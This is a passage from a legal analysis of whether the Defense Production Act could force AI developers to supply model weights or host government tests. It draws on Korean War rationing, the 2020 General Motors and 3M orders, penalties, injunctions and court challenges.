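Of these, only a directive could plausibly cover a demand for weights. By definition, a directive requires a person to "take or refrain from taking certain actions", and sending a file is an action. But the examples in the definition all concern how a company uses its resources, and none involves delivering something to the government.

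### The scarcity finding in Section 101(b)

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, like the Congressional Research Service, applies the Act's scarcity finding too broadly. Its proposal for government vaccine production, *Building a Public Pandemic Production Facility*, lists the finding as a requirement for allocation.

The text in the U.S. Code requires a scarcity finding only when the government controls a material's general distribution in the civilian market, and the Commerce rules follow this wording. Summaries that describe a broader requirement also conflict with practice, because agencies place hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year and the president does not make a finding for each one.

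A directive to deliver one copy of a model to a government laboratory would therefore not need the finding. An allocation of testing capacity arguably never needs it either, because computing time is a service and Section 101(b) mentions only materials. But President Trump's March 2020 order on medical supplies included services when it referred to controlling the distribution of "such materials (including applicable services)" in the civilian market. A cautious administration would therefore make the finding before it rationed computing power across the economy.

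The finding would matter more if the government wanted to keep a model off the market until testers had finished. If the model counts as a material, barring its sale would much more clearly be control of general distribution than taking a copy would. The president would have to find that the model was "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense". He would also have to find that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without significantly dislocating the model's normal distribution and causing appreciable hardship. Those findings make sense when the military and civilians are competing for the same copper, but they are hard to make about a model that the government wants to withhold because it may be dangerous.

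Under the Commerce rules, the secretary makes the finding in writing and sends it through the national security and homeland security advisers to the president for approval. An agency that wanted weights would benefit from avoiding that process, but it would still have to satisfy the department's separate rule about insufficient supply.

### Whether a copy of the weights can be allocated

Computing capacity is easy to allocate because a chip running a government test cannot serve a paying customer at the same time. A developer's testing staff have limited time in the same way. The Act's exclusion of employment contracts appears only in the priority half of Section 101(a), but it would be surprising if the government could use the allocation half to conscript engineers. Public Citizen quotes a government lawyer who told the Senate in 1950 that the exclusion was meant to avoid any suggestion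 of "manpower control". An allocation could probably require a company to assign its existing staff to a test, while leaving them free to resign.

But rated orders can usually secure this kind of help. A developer asked to run one set of tests would move them to the front of the queue. The Commerce Department would have reason to allocate capacity only if the government's needs were unusually large, for instance if several agencies had to test many models at once after a serious attack.

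The allocation power is hard to apply to model weights because a copy takes nothing away from the developer or its customers. A developer could argue that allocating means dividing a limited supply among competing uses, and that demanding an extra copy doesn't do this. It could add that Congress would have had little need for the requisition power in Title II, which has since lapsed, if "allocate" already let the president take things for the government's own use. A directive to hand over weights would look especially like requisition if it came without a purchase order.

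The government could reply that Section 101(a) does not mention shortages. The 1942 law let the president allocate materials or facilities when he was satisfied that defense needs would cause a shortage, according to the passage quoted in *Walter Brown & Sons, Inc. v. Bowles*, a U.S. District Court decision. In 1950 Congress reused that law's language about manner and conditions but dropped the shortage requirement. When it added a scarcity test to Section 101(b) in 1953, it applied the test only to general distribution. This history is good evidence that the president need not find a shortage before every allocation. It is weaker evidence that "allocate" covers things that cannot run short, since Congress may still have had rationing in mind when it kept the verb.

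The government's best answer is that the definition of materials includes some technical information. Information can always be copied without depriving its owner of it, so if the president can allocate information at all, allocation must sometimes mean deciding who receives a copy.

Supporters of wider vaccine production made a similar argument during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *How to Vaccinate the World, Part 2*, Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, and Jishian Ravinthiran, then a student there, argued that the allocation power let the government make vaccine companies share their manufacturing know-how, because know-how is technical information ancillary to a product. Public Citizen proposed that the president issue an "Allocation Directive" requiring mRNA vaccine makers to transfer their technology to a government-owned plant. Both proposals included compensation for the companies.

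These published arguments come closest to a case for allocating weights, because manufacturing secrets, like weights, are valuable, closely guarded and easy to share without using them up. But the vaccines were scarce, and the know-how would have helped other factories make more. Giving government testers a copy of a model would not relieve any shortage. The government could say that it lacked models to test on classified networks, but that would only restate its wish to have a copy.

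The know-how also fitted the word "ancillary" better because it helped people make a separate product, whereas the weights are the main thing the government would be asking for. If the weights count as a product in their own right, the government does not need the reference to technical information to bring them within the Act, but it loses its best evidence that Congress meant the president to allocate things that can be copied freely.

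No court appears to have ruled on the vaccine argument. Kapczynski and Ravinthiran cited a deal in which Merck agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. An official told reporters that the possibility of using the Act had played a role, but the government described the deal as voluntary. The deal therefore does not show that an allocation order could have required Merck to help.

Under the Act's current text, the developer seems to have the better argument against an allocation of its weights, though not by a wide margin. The Act gives the president very broad discretion over the manner, conditions and extent of an allocation, and a judge inclined to defer on national security might not look closely at what "allocate" means.

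### Rationing metals in the Korean War

The Korean War produced the clearest examples of allocation. According to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, President Truman said when he signed the Act that it would help manufacturers get the steel, aluminum and copper they needed for defense orders. He said it would also let the government cut production of non-essential civilian goods that used these metals.

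The National Production Authority, a Commerce Department agency, directed metal supplies by limiting civilian use. Time (1950) reported that in late 1950 the agency ordered a 15 percent cut in non-defense copper use for January and February 1951 and a 20 percent cut for March. It also cut civilian use of zinc by 20 percent and nickel by 35 percent for the same quarter. Carmakers expected to build 10 percent fewer cars because they had no practical substitute for copper in radiators.

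These measures were not enough. In *Red gold*, a history of wartime copper supply, Dorn (2024) found that officials first tried to avoid disruptive controls. When that failed, they adopted the much stricter Controlled Materials Plan, which divided the main metals among approved uses.

Scientific laboratories had their own quarterly limits. From July 1951, each could certify its own need and obtain up to five tons of carbon steel, half a ton of most alloy steels and 300 pounds of stainless steel, according to Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951). An allotment of computing time to model testers could work in much the same way.

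In each of these cases, metal that went to one user was unavailable to another. The Korean War record therefore strongly supports allocating chips in a shortage, but it includes nothing comparable to forcing a company to provide a copy of its model weights.

Baker wrote in 2021 that the executive branch appeared not to have used the allocation power since the Korean War, except to designate civilian aircraft for military use in an emergency. As a result, neither officials nor companies had tested what "manner", "conditions" and "extent" mean. Baker thought such broad wording might make presidents hesitate to use the power. He recommended asking the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for its view, and wanted the limits settled before a crisis forced the government to allocate electricity, cloud storage or computing power.

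Baker also expected someone to argue in court that the power had lapsed through disuse. That argument looks weak because Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 101 and the government had used the allocation power only a year before he wrote.

### FEMA's export order of April 2020

Baker's account omits an order that FEMA issued early in the pandemic, after the Trump administration's dispute with 3M over respirators. The order, in FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020), reserved five types of protective equipment for domestic use: N95 respirators, other disposable filtering respirators, reusable respirators with their filters, surgical masks and medical gloves. FEMA (2020) again called it an "allocation order" in a statement on April 22, so the agency almost certainly thought it was using its allocation power.

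Nobody could export these goods without FEMA's approval. Customs officers held each shipment while FEMA decided whether to return some or all of it for domestic use, buy it under a rated order, or let it leave the country. FEMA considered the quantity and quality of the goods, possible hoarding or price gouging, disruption to supply chains, humanitarian needs and foreign relations.

The order exempted some established exports. FEMA would not buy goods from a US manufacturer's shipment if the manufacturer had held export agreements continuously since at least January 1, 2020, and had distributed at least 80 percent of its domestic production of that item in the United States over the previous twelve months. FEMA could waive this exemption if it considered that necessary or appropriate for national defense.

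The order ran from April 7 to August 10, 2020. FEMA then issued a second temporary rule, due to last until December 31, with a revised list that added surgical gowns, according to the American Hospital Association.

The order is a weak precedent for obtaining weights. It covered finished goods that companies were already shipping, at a time when domestic need exceeded supply, and the president had made the scarcity finding under Section 101(b). FEMA also separated keeping goods in the country from acquiring them, and planned to issue a rated order and buy any shipment it wanted for itself. An agency that copied this method for AI could perhaps stop a developer from sending a model abroad, but it would still need a rated order to get the model, and the developer could raise its usual objections to that order.

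The order is more useful to the government as an example of how quickly it can act. President Trump asked for the order on April 3, and it took effect four days later. The Act exempts regulations issued under it from the general federal law on rulemaking, and lets an agency issue a temporary rule without public comment in "urgent and compelling circumstances". The agency must allow at least 30 days for comment before making the rule final. In an AI emergency, the Commerce Department could try to use the same procedure to suspend its rule that allocations can be used only when supply is insufficient. A developer would then have to argue from the statute that the president cannot "allocate" something by demanding another copy of it.

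## What the COVID-19 orders to General Motors and 3M show

In the spring of 2020, President Trump used the Act against two companies by name. On March 27 he told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to make General Motors (GM) accept orders for ventilators, which GM had just begun preparing to build. On April 2 he told FEMA to acquire respirators from 3M, which already made tens of millions of them a month. The GM order is the best modern evidence for the broad reading, because the president claimed the power to make a company supply something outside its usual business. But GM had already decided to build the ventilators before the order.

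### GM before the order

GM joined the effort through StopTheSpread.org, a coalition of business leaders that introduced it to Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle. Executives of the two companies first spoke on March 17 and 18, and a GM team flew to Seattle the next day, according to BioSpace's *First General Motors-Ventec Critical Care V+Pro Ventilators Ready for Delivery*. On March 20 the companies announced in GM's *Joint Statement on Collaboration to Increase Ventilator Production* (2020) that GM would help Ventec make more ventilators. A week later, GM was setting up an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, to build the ventilators itself (GM, 2020). The companies had worked out where to get the more than 700 parts each ventilator needed, and GM was contributing its resources at cost.

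The talks with the government went less smoothly. Ventec, not GM, was conducting them, Krisher (2020) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump issues order in effort to force General Motors to produce ventilators*. FEMA had asked several times that week for prices at different quantities but had not chosen one. The White House had planned to announce a deal but canceled the announcement after FEMA asked for more time to consider the cost. According to *After Considering $1 Billion Price Tag for Ventilators* (2020), a news report from that week, the estimated cost was more than $1 billion, including several hundred million dollars upfront for GM to retool the plant.

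On March 27, Trump complained on Twitter that GM had promised 40,000 ventilators "very quickly", was now offering only 6,000 for late April, and wanted "top dollar". Ventec said it had changed its numbers and prices only because government agencies asked for a range. Trump signed the order the same day. In *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order*, Trump (2020) called the negotiations "productive" but said the virus was too urgent a threat for ordinary contracting and that "GM was wasting time".

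### What the president ordered and what GM delivered

The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company* was a short memorandum directing the health secretary to "use any and all authority available under the Act" to require GM to "accept, perform, and prioritize" contracts for however many ventilators the secretary thought appropriate. The memorandum set no quantity, price or delivery date, so it was an instruction to HHS rather than a rated order. GM had nothing to accept or refuse until HHS sent it a contract. Trump told reporters that "maybe we won't even need the full activation".

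HHS announced the contract on April 8. GM would build 30,000 ventilators for the national stockpile for $489.4 million, and had already said it would make ventilators whether or not the government required it to (Michigan Public, 2020). GM had to deliver 6,132 ventilators by June 1 and all 30,000 by the end of August, according to a factsheet by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

The price came to about $16,300 per ventilator. A distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs $16,800 for the same device a year earlier, according to Today's Medical Developments' *GM wins $489 million ventilator contract*. The government got a small discount, but the order may not have produced it, because GM had offered to work at cost before Trump signed the order. The drop from $1 billion to $489.4 million doesn't show what the order achieved either, because the government had not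 yet decided how many ventilators it wanted when it balked at the higher figure.

GM delivered on time. The first ventilators reached two Chicago-area hospitals in April, about a month after the companies' first call. GM's *General Motors and Ventec Life Systems Complete Delivery of 30,000 V+Pro* (2020) reports that the companies filled the order in 154 days, with the 30,000th ventilator going to HHS on August 31. That implies a start date of March 30, nine days before HHS announced the contract. After completing the order, GM handed the Kokomo operation over to Ventec.

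The government's records of GM's contract may be inaccurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the contract at $476.1 million with an award date of May 4, but GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) says that it could not verify every date. HHS may also have supplied inaccurate data. An audit by its inspector general (OIG), *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*, found inaccurate entries for four of the five largest ventilator contracts, and GM's was almost certainly one of the five. The audit also found that HHS had not always monitored the suppliers properly, and so could not tell whether it had spent the money reasonably.

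The people involved disagreed about whether the order made a difference. Peter Navarro, Trump's manufacturing adviser, said it was necessary because GM had "dragged its heels for days" before committing to invest in the Kokomo plant. GM and Ventec said it changed nothing because they were already moving as fast as they could (Krisher, 2020, *How GM's ventilator plan went from Trump praise to doghouse within days*). The timeline supports the companies' account, since they had announced their partnership a week before the order and were already preparing the plant.

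The priority rating on the contract probably helped, because some of Ventec's suppliers could not make enough parts. The Hill's *GM to produce 30,000 ventilators under $500M Defense Production Act contract* quotes the health secretary, Alex Azar, as saying that rated contracts help manufacturers "get the supplies they need". But GM would have had the same advantage if it had voluntarily accepted a rated contract.

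### How far the GM order supports the broad reading

The government could reasonably argue that the word "accept" in the memorandum shows the president did not think Section 101 was limited to products a company already supplied. Otherwise, he would have had no basis for requiring GM to accept an order for ventilators. Congress has also extended Section 101 three times since then without ruling out such orders, and courts sometimes treat a renewal as approval of how the executive branch has used a law. But these extensions were short, and the latest changed only the expiry date. A court would more readily infer approval of a long-settled practice than of a single order that nobody contested.

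The memorandum also contains little legal reasoning. It referred to "any and all authority available under the Act" without explaining why the Act would cover a product new to the company. By the time Trump signed it, GM was publicly offering to build ventilators. A supporter of the existing-supply reading could therefore argue that GM had entered the business nine days earlier and that HHS had only given its own order priority. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that had announced plans to license copies of its weights and then received a government order for one.

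Other pandemic contracts suggest that the government rarely needed the broad reading. GAO lists 25 rated contracts for medical supplies from March to September 2020, and GM seems to be the only contractor clearly working outside its normal business. Ford also helped make ventilators, but HHS placed that contract with Ford's partner, General Electric, an established manufacturer. HHS could likewise have contracted with Ventec and left GM as Ventec's subcontractor.

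The officials using the power also had little experience with it. Only three of 20 HHS contracting officers had used Title I before, and HHS had given them no formal training. Requests to use the Act during the pandemic normally went through three review bodies, ending with the White House Coronavirus Task Force. FEMA officials told GAO that some requests, specifically for ventilators, skipped this process because the president approved them directly by memorandum. The GM order is therefore poor evidence of how government lawyers would read Section 101 after careful study.

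The GM order also did not test the Commerce rules, including a company's right to refuse an order for an item it does not supply. HHS has its own priorities system for health resources, which it was still finalizing in November 2020. The Commerce rules would apply to an AI developer and would give it a stronger argument for refusing than GM's silence might suggest.

### 3M's respirators and the dispute over exports

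3M was a much more typical target for a priority order. It was making 35 million N95 respirators a month in the United States, mostly for American customers. GAO lists a $172.9 million rated contract between 3M and HHS dated March 26, a week before Trump's memorandum about the company.

The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company* directed FEMA to obtain as many respirators as it considered appropriate from any suitable 3M subsidiary or affiliate. This wording mattered because 3M also made respirators abroad, including in China. Whether Section 101 can compel a foreign affiliate is a difficult question, but nobody had to answer it because 3M agreed to import the respirators. The question would matter less for model weights, since a developer in the United States could normally send the file without involving a foreign affiliate.

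In a statement the next day, 3M (2020) accepted the order to put FEMA first and said it had already been working with the administration on this. It had just obtained China's approval to ship 10 million respirators to the United States. But 3M objected to a separate request that it stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. It argued that health workers there depended on them, and that other countries would probably retaliate by blocking their own exports, leaving the United States with fewer respirators overall.

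The memorandum did not mention exports, so 3M was resisting a request rather than an order. IndustryWeek's *3M Resists White House Request to Stop Mask Exports* made the same point at the time. The government could turn the request into an order, and FEMA's order restricting exports of protective equipment took effect on April 7.

By then the two sides had settled. On April 6, 3M (2020) announced that it would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its factory in China, and continue exporting to Canada and Latin America. The administration would try to remove export and regulatory obstacles. 3M said it had not changed its prices. The Nation (Thailand)'s *3M will import masks from China for U.S. to resolve dispute* reported that Trump called the agreement "very amicable".

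The government got more from this compromise than it could have by stopping the exports. The imports were to average 55.5 million respirators a month, while 3M exported only a "small proportion" of the 35 million it made in the United States. FEMA placed six rated orders with 3M between April 15 and August 29, totaling $104.3 million. A FEMA official told GAO that 3M had delivered 166.5 million respirators by September 10, which matches the April target, although the deliveries may have taken longer than three months. The government also awarded 3M $202 million to expand its American production.

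3M could bargain because the government needed its help to bring in respirators from abroad. An AI developer would have similar leverage over hosted testing, which depends on its engineers to set up access and explain the results. It would have less leverage after handing over model weights, although the government would need its cooperation again when a better model came out.

### Rated orders for vaccines and other supplies

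Most pandemic orders caused no public dispute. Agencies put priority ratings on 73 contracts and orders for COVID-19 supplies between March 2020 and September 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The first were for respirators and ventilators, and later ones were for vaccines, treatments and tests. Six were for vaccine manufacturing contracts. By comparison, agencies place hundreds of thousands of ratings in an ordinary year. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) gives military aircraft and ships as examples.

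Companies generally liked having a rating. Vaccine makers told GAO that it helped them keep supplies flowing steadily. Another company used its rating to get meltblown fabric, the filter material in N95 respirators, in time to meet its delivery date. Trump (2020), in *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order*, likewise said that the ventilator order he signed that day, April 2, would help six manufacturers, including General Electric and Medtronic, secure the supplies they needed.

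Federal funding also led some companies to expand production. GAO interviewed six companies that received it, and three said they would not have made the investment otherwise. Early in the pandemic, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb had similarly told clients in *Use of Authorities Under the Defense Production Act in Response to COVID-19* that, whatever the Act's theoretical limits, its practical effect had mainly been to give companies incentives.

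An AI developer might welcome a rated contract for hosted tests for the same reason the vaccine makers welcomed theirs. If chips were scarce, it could pass the rating on to its cloud provider and get computing power ahead of competitors. An order for a copy of the weights would not bring this benefit, because the developer needs no scarce supplies to copy a file. The fact that companies welcomed most pandemic orders is therefore a poor guide to how a developer would react to an order for its weights.

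Giving one customer priority can delay orders for others. One vaccine maker warned GAO that the ratings could reduce supplies of other medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine. Officials also worried about liquid oxygen, which hospitals, water treatment plants and space launch sites all use, and about the resin used in both syringes and firehoses.

Ratings also lose much of their value when too many companies have them. In 2020, more than ten companies with rated contracts were trying to buy meltblown fabric at the same time. HHS helped them find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric. It later wrote a template for its staff to assess how a proposed rating would affect other contracts and suppliers.

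Hosted testing could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If several agencies placed rated orders with developers that all rented chips from one cloud company, the orders would compete with one another and with commercial work. Commerce could reduce the risk by making agencies assess the effects first, as HHS did.

### Comparing the pandemic orders with orders for AI

An order for hosted tests would resemble the 3M order in most respects if the tests used a model the developer already sold. Neither the 3M order nor the General Motors order closely resembles an order for weights.

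| | GM's ventilators | 3M's respirators | Hosted tests | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company already supply it? | No, but it was preparing to | Yes | Often, at least for released models | Usually not |
| Who set the price? | The two sides negotiated it | 3M kept its existing prices | The developer's price list covers access but not staff time | There is usually no existing price |
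| Did the company resist? | No | Only over exports | Less likely | More likely |
| Did the government receive trade secrets? | No | No | Few, if the weights stay with the developer | Yes |
| Did a court rule? | No | No | No known order | No known order |

Ventec shared some secret information with GM because GM was building Ventec's design. But Ventec did so as a willing partner, and the government received only finished machines. If Ventec had refused, HHS would have had to find authority to make one company give its design to another, and Trump's memorandum did not name Ventec. The case therefore gives no support to the idea that a rated order can force a company to hand over its most valuable secret. It also would not help an agency that tried to bypass a developer by ordering a cloud company to copy the weights stored on its servers.

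Another ventilator contract shows that the government can get a bad price even with a priority rating. In 2014, HHS secured an option to buy 10,000 ventilators from Philips at $3,280 each, according to a letter from the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy asking for an investigation. In April 2020, HHS agreed to pay Philips $646.7 million for 43,000 ventilators, or about $15,000 each. At the earlier price, they would have cost about $141 million. The subcommittee estimated that HHS had overpaid by as much as $500 million, MedTech Dive reported. An agency negotiating for model weights that nobody had bought before would have no earlier contract price to refer to, and could easily do worse.

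HHS was at least able to stop buying ventilators. By September 2020 it had ended contracts early with three suppliers, including Philips. An agency could cancel a series of hosted tests in the same way. But canceling an order for weights after delivery would leave the government with a copy, so the developer would need a clause requiring the agency to delete it.

Outsiders might not learn of an order for AI testing. Of the 25 rated contracts for medical supplies that GAO identified, the federal procurement database labeled only four as rated. HHS and FEMA publicized many of their orders because they wanted the public to know that supplies were coming. An agency testing a model for its ability to attack power grids would have good reason to keep its order secret. Rated orders for hosted tests may therefore already exist, but a disputed order for weights would be harder to keep secret because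 the developer could take it to court.

Neither GM nor 3M sued, and both had strong reasons to cooperate. Hospitals were running short of equipment, and Congressional Research Service analysts note that some members of Congress were urging Trump to use the Act faster. Suing to avoid making ventilators would have badly damaged a company's reputation. An AI developer could more easily defend a refusal to the public, especially if it argued that a second copy of a dangerous model would give thieves another target.

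GM's cooperation also mattered in practice because the company had to find suppliers, bring back workers, and learn to make a complicated medical device within weeks. An unwilling company could have worked slowly without openly disobeying, and the government would have struggled to prove it. A developer could also stall on an order to retrain a model or, to a lesser extent, to host tests. But a copy of the weights works equally well whether or not the developer wanted to provide it. The government would therefore need the developer's cooperation much less, and the developer's protection would depend almost entirely on the legal question that GM never raised.

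## Penalties, court challenges and the use of threats

A developer that willfully refuses a valid order under Section 101 commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. Congress set the maximum fine in 1950 and has never raised it. Violations of the regulations carry the same penalty, so it applies to allocation orders as well as rated orders.

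### Fines and prison

The maximum fine is higher than the $10,000 stated in the Act, though still small for a large company. A general federal law on criminal fines sets maximums by the seriousness of the offense. The Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term* shows that a crime with a maximum sentence of one year is a Class A misdemeanor. For that class, a court can fine an individual up to $100,000 and an organization up to $200,000. An older law keeps its lower fine only if it exempts itself "by specific reference", and the Act's penalty section does not.

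Official descriptions of the penalty have not always reflected this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (2020) gave the Act's maximum as $10,000. By April 2025 the Commerce rules had replaced the number with a reference to the Act, but FEMA's parallel rule still includes the $10,000 figure.

The fine can also rise to twice what the offender gained or someone else lost. If a developer ignored a rated order for testing and earned $3 million by using the same chips for other customers, a court could fine it $6 million. The gain would be much harder to calculate if the developer had refused to copy its weights, because keeping a file secret brings in no identifiable sum. The judge may skip the calculation if it would unduly complicate sentencing.

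The government could also order military articles under the Selective Service Act. Violations carry a maximum of three years in prison, which makes the offense a felony and raises the maximum fine for an organization to at least $500,000.

Executives would probably worry more about prison than about the fine. The Act's penalty applies to "any person", so prosecutors could charge both the company and whoever decided to refuse the order. Under the general law, the company also couldn't use its assets to pay a fine imposed on a director, officer or employee unless the court found that state law expressly permits it.

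Prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful, which in criminal law generally means the defendant knew it was unlawful. A developer that replied in writing and on time, citing one of the grounds for refusal in the Commerce rules, would have a good defense. That defense would weaken once Commerce directed the developer to accept the order. Under the 2020 rules, the government could also treat a failure to correct a violation as willful, even if the original violation was inadvertent.

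### Injunctions

The government could obtain the weights or the tests through an injunction, whereas a criminal case would be slow and a conviction would not provide them. Under Section 706 of the Act, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance when the president believes that someone has violated the Act or is about to, so it doesn't have to wait for the delivery date to pass.

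Under Section 706, the government can seek an injunction without posting a bond, which other parties may have to do. It can sue where the violation occurred or where the defendant does business, so a developer with customers across the country could be sued in many districts. The government can still sue over a refusal if the Act lapses afterward.

The section also provides that an injunction "shall be granted" once the government has shown a violation, but a judge could probably still refuse one. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that nearly identical words in a wartime price-control law did not require judges to grant an injunction. A developer could also argue that the order was invalid, since refusing an invalid order does not violate the Act.

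If the developer lost and still refused to comply, it would be in contempt of court, and the judge could fine it for each day it refused. A fine of $1 million a day would total about $30 million after a month, and the judge could raise the daily amount or jail the responsible executives. An injunction is therefore a much more effective tool than the Act's criminal fine.

### Complying under protest

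A developer that refuses an order and waits for the government to sue risks a court finding the order valid. Rozenshtein reports that Bullock therefore expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

A restraining order normally lasts only a couple of weeks. To stop the government for longer, the developer would need a preliminary injunction. To get one, it would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored an injunction.

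Complying under protest works fairly well for hosted tests, because the developer keeps its weights and can argue about legality and payment afterward. But the developer would struggle to show irreparable harm, since it would mainly lose staff time and computing capacity. It would have a better argument against tests of a version without safety training, because those tests could reveal how to make the model do dangerous things.

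A developer ordered to hand over model weights needs a ruling before it delivers them. It has fifteen working days to answer a DO order and would be wise to sue within that time. Its claim of irreparable harm would be strong because no later judgment could guarantee that the weights were still secret. The government would answer that the developer could seek compensation and that delay endangered national security. A judge might look for a compromise, such as hosted tests while the case continued, or a sealed copy that nobody could open before the ruling.

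If the developer delivered the weights and later won its case, a court could order the government to return or delete them, but recovery would be unreliable in practice. The Act has no procedure for this, so the developer would have to rely on the court's general powers. The order would also have to specify what counted as a copy. By then the agency might have backups, retrained versions and copies at a contractor's laboratory, some of them on classified networks that the developer's engineers could not inspect. The court could require sworn statements from officials, but it could not undo what testers had learned about the model.

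### The Sable pipeline case

A recent case over an oil pipeline shows how long a challenge can take. The pipeline ruptured in California in 2015 and spilled about 2,500 barrels of crude oil. Its current owner, Sable Offshore, wanted to restart it, but state regulators blocked the restart. On March 13, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the Act to order Sable to restart the pipeline immediately, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright*.

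California sued, moved the case to another federal district on March 31, and asked for a preliminary injunction in early May, as Bloomberg Law's *California Seeks to Block Energy Department Sable Restart Order* (2026) reported. The state argued that nothing in the Act lets a federal official order a company to defy generally applicable state laws, according to Law360's *California Seeks Stay Of Energy Secretary’s Order Restarting Santa Ynez Unit* (2026).

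Judge Stephen Wilson rejected California's request on August 19, more than five months after Wright's order. Oil had been flowing for most of that time. If a developer handed over its weights and then waited that long for a ruling, the government could finish its tests before the court decided.

The judge held that the order overrides any state law that would keep Sable from running the pipeline, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*. He also ruled that the federal order prevailed despite an earlier court decree that California had relied on, Columbia Gorge News reported. In April, by contrast, a state court in Santa Barbara had ruled that the federal order did not nullify the court's own injunction against Sable, according to the Governor of California (2026), whose administration was fighting the restart. The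 Miami Herald reported that the practical effect of that ruling was unclear.

The August decision is useful to the government, but it does not settle whether a company can refuse an order. Sable wanted to operate the pipeline, so nobody had to decide whether the Act could force an unwilling owner to do so. The government also was not asking for the pipeline's design or any other secret.

The decision bears more directly on a developer that cites state law as a reason to refuse. If a state prohibited developers from sharing certain data or models, the government could argue that a rated order overrode the prohibition. But that argument would not help if the Act did not authorize the order.

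*Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) said the ruling would probably embolden the government but "won't be the last word". Government lawyers can also prepare for a disputed order. In this case, the Justice Department issued an opinion on the president's powers under the Act shortly before Wright acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Produce Sable Pipeline Correspondence*.

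### How closely courts can review an order

The Administrative Procedure Act governs how agencies make rules and how courts review their decisions. The Defense Production Act exempts "any regulation" issued under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and hearings (sections 551 through 559 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code). The exemption doesn't mention the later chapter on judicial review. A rated order to one company is probably not a regulation, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it.

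The Act's history supports a developer's argument that Congress meant to leave individual orders open to ordinary review. Until 1992 the Act excluded all "functions exercised" under it from almost the whole Administrative Procedure Act. Congress then replaced that language with the narrower exemption for regulations. California included an Administrative Procedure Act claim in its challenge to the Sable order, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog.

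Under ordinary review, a court can set aside an order that exceeds the agency's authority, breaks required procedures or lacks a reasoned explanation. An agency that had only added a priority rating to a contract could struggle to defend its reasoning, because it would need records showing why it wanted the weights and why hosted tests would not be enough.

The president could avoid some of this by signing the order personally. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer could still sue the official who carried out the order, but it would probably have to show that the order exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that it was poorly explained.

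The wording of Section 101 could also limit court review. It lets the president prioritize contracts that "he deems necessary or appropriate" for national defense. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the director of the CIA dismiss employees whenever he deemed it necessary or advisable. The Court held that this wording left judges no standard for reviewing a dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, although the employee could still bring constitutional claims.

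By analogy, a court would be reluctant to second-guess the president's view that a cyber test serves national defense. But courts do decide what the statute means, including whether weights are a "material" and whether the government can compel a company to supply a product it has never sold. A developer should therefore spend little effort arguing that the tests are unnecessary.

### *Eastern Air Lines* and informal priorities

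The best judicial support for a broad priority power is the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976). In the 1960s, Eastern ordered nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas. Ninety arrived an average of 80 days late, and Eastern sued. A jury found for Eastern, and the trial court entered a judgment of about $24.6 million.

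McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War. The Commerce Department had given civil airliners the same DO rating as military aircraft, so military orders were not supposed to go first. In late 1965 the Pentagon asked for the civilian rating to be removed. Manufacturers and airlines objected, and the Pentagon withdrew its request on condition that the industry informally put particular military orders ahead of civilian ones. Officials told individual companies that the government would issue a formal directive if they resisted.

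The trial judge had accepted only formal ratings and directives as an excuse for late delivery. The appeals court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. It called Section 101 "a sweeping delegation of power" and held that the government could seek priority through informal persuasion, written or oral. It also held that both the contract and Section 707 of the Act protected a supplier that complied from liability for the resulting delays.

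A developer that relies on the Commerce rules should worry about part of the court's reasoning. Eastern argued that the manufacturer could have resisted because the government was breaking its own regulations, which gave the civilian orders equal priority. The court thought resistance would have been futile because the same officials could have withdrawn the civilian rating or issued a directive. It treated that rating as a tool of defense policy, not a right of the contracting parties. The government could make the same argument about the exception for items a company does not supply, since Commerce can lift that exception too.

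The comparison is limited. The civilian rating was a privilege the government had granted, whereas the "not supplied" exception protects a company from an obligation. More importantly, the suppliers already made engines and landing gear, and the dispute was about whose orders were filled first, so the court did not have to consider a company that refused to supply something new. The case was also a contract suit between two businesses, and the ruling does not bind federal courts in California, where several leading developers are based.

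*Eastern Air Lines* therefore strongly supports an order that gives government tests priority over other work. It offers little support for an order to hand over weights, beyond its general deference to the government.

### Major questions and compelled speech

The developer's main argument against that deference is the major questions doctrine. As Rozenshtein noted, the Supreme Court used it in 2026 against the administration's tariffs. But the tariffs affected imports across the whole economy, and a single order for a copy of one model would have a much smaller direct effect.

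The developer would argue that if "capable of their performance" covers copying a file that a company has never sold, the government could use the same words to demand source code, drug formulas or chip designs from almost any company. This breadth makes the doctrine more relevant to weights than to hosted access. The doctrine would apply most strongly to a requirement that every leading developer hand over its weights or pass a test before releasing a model.

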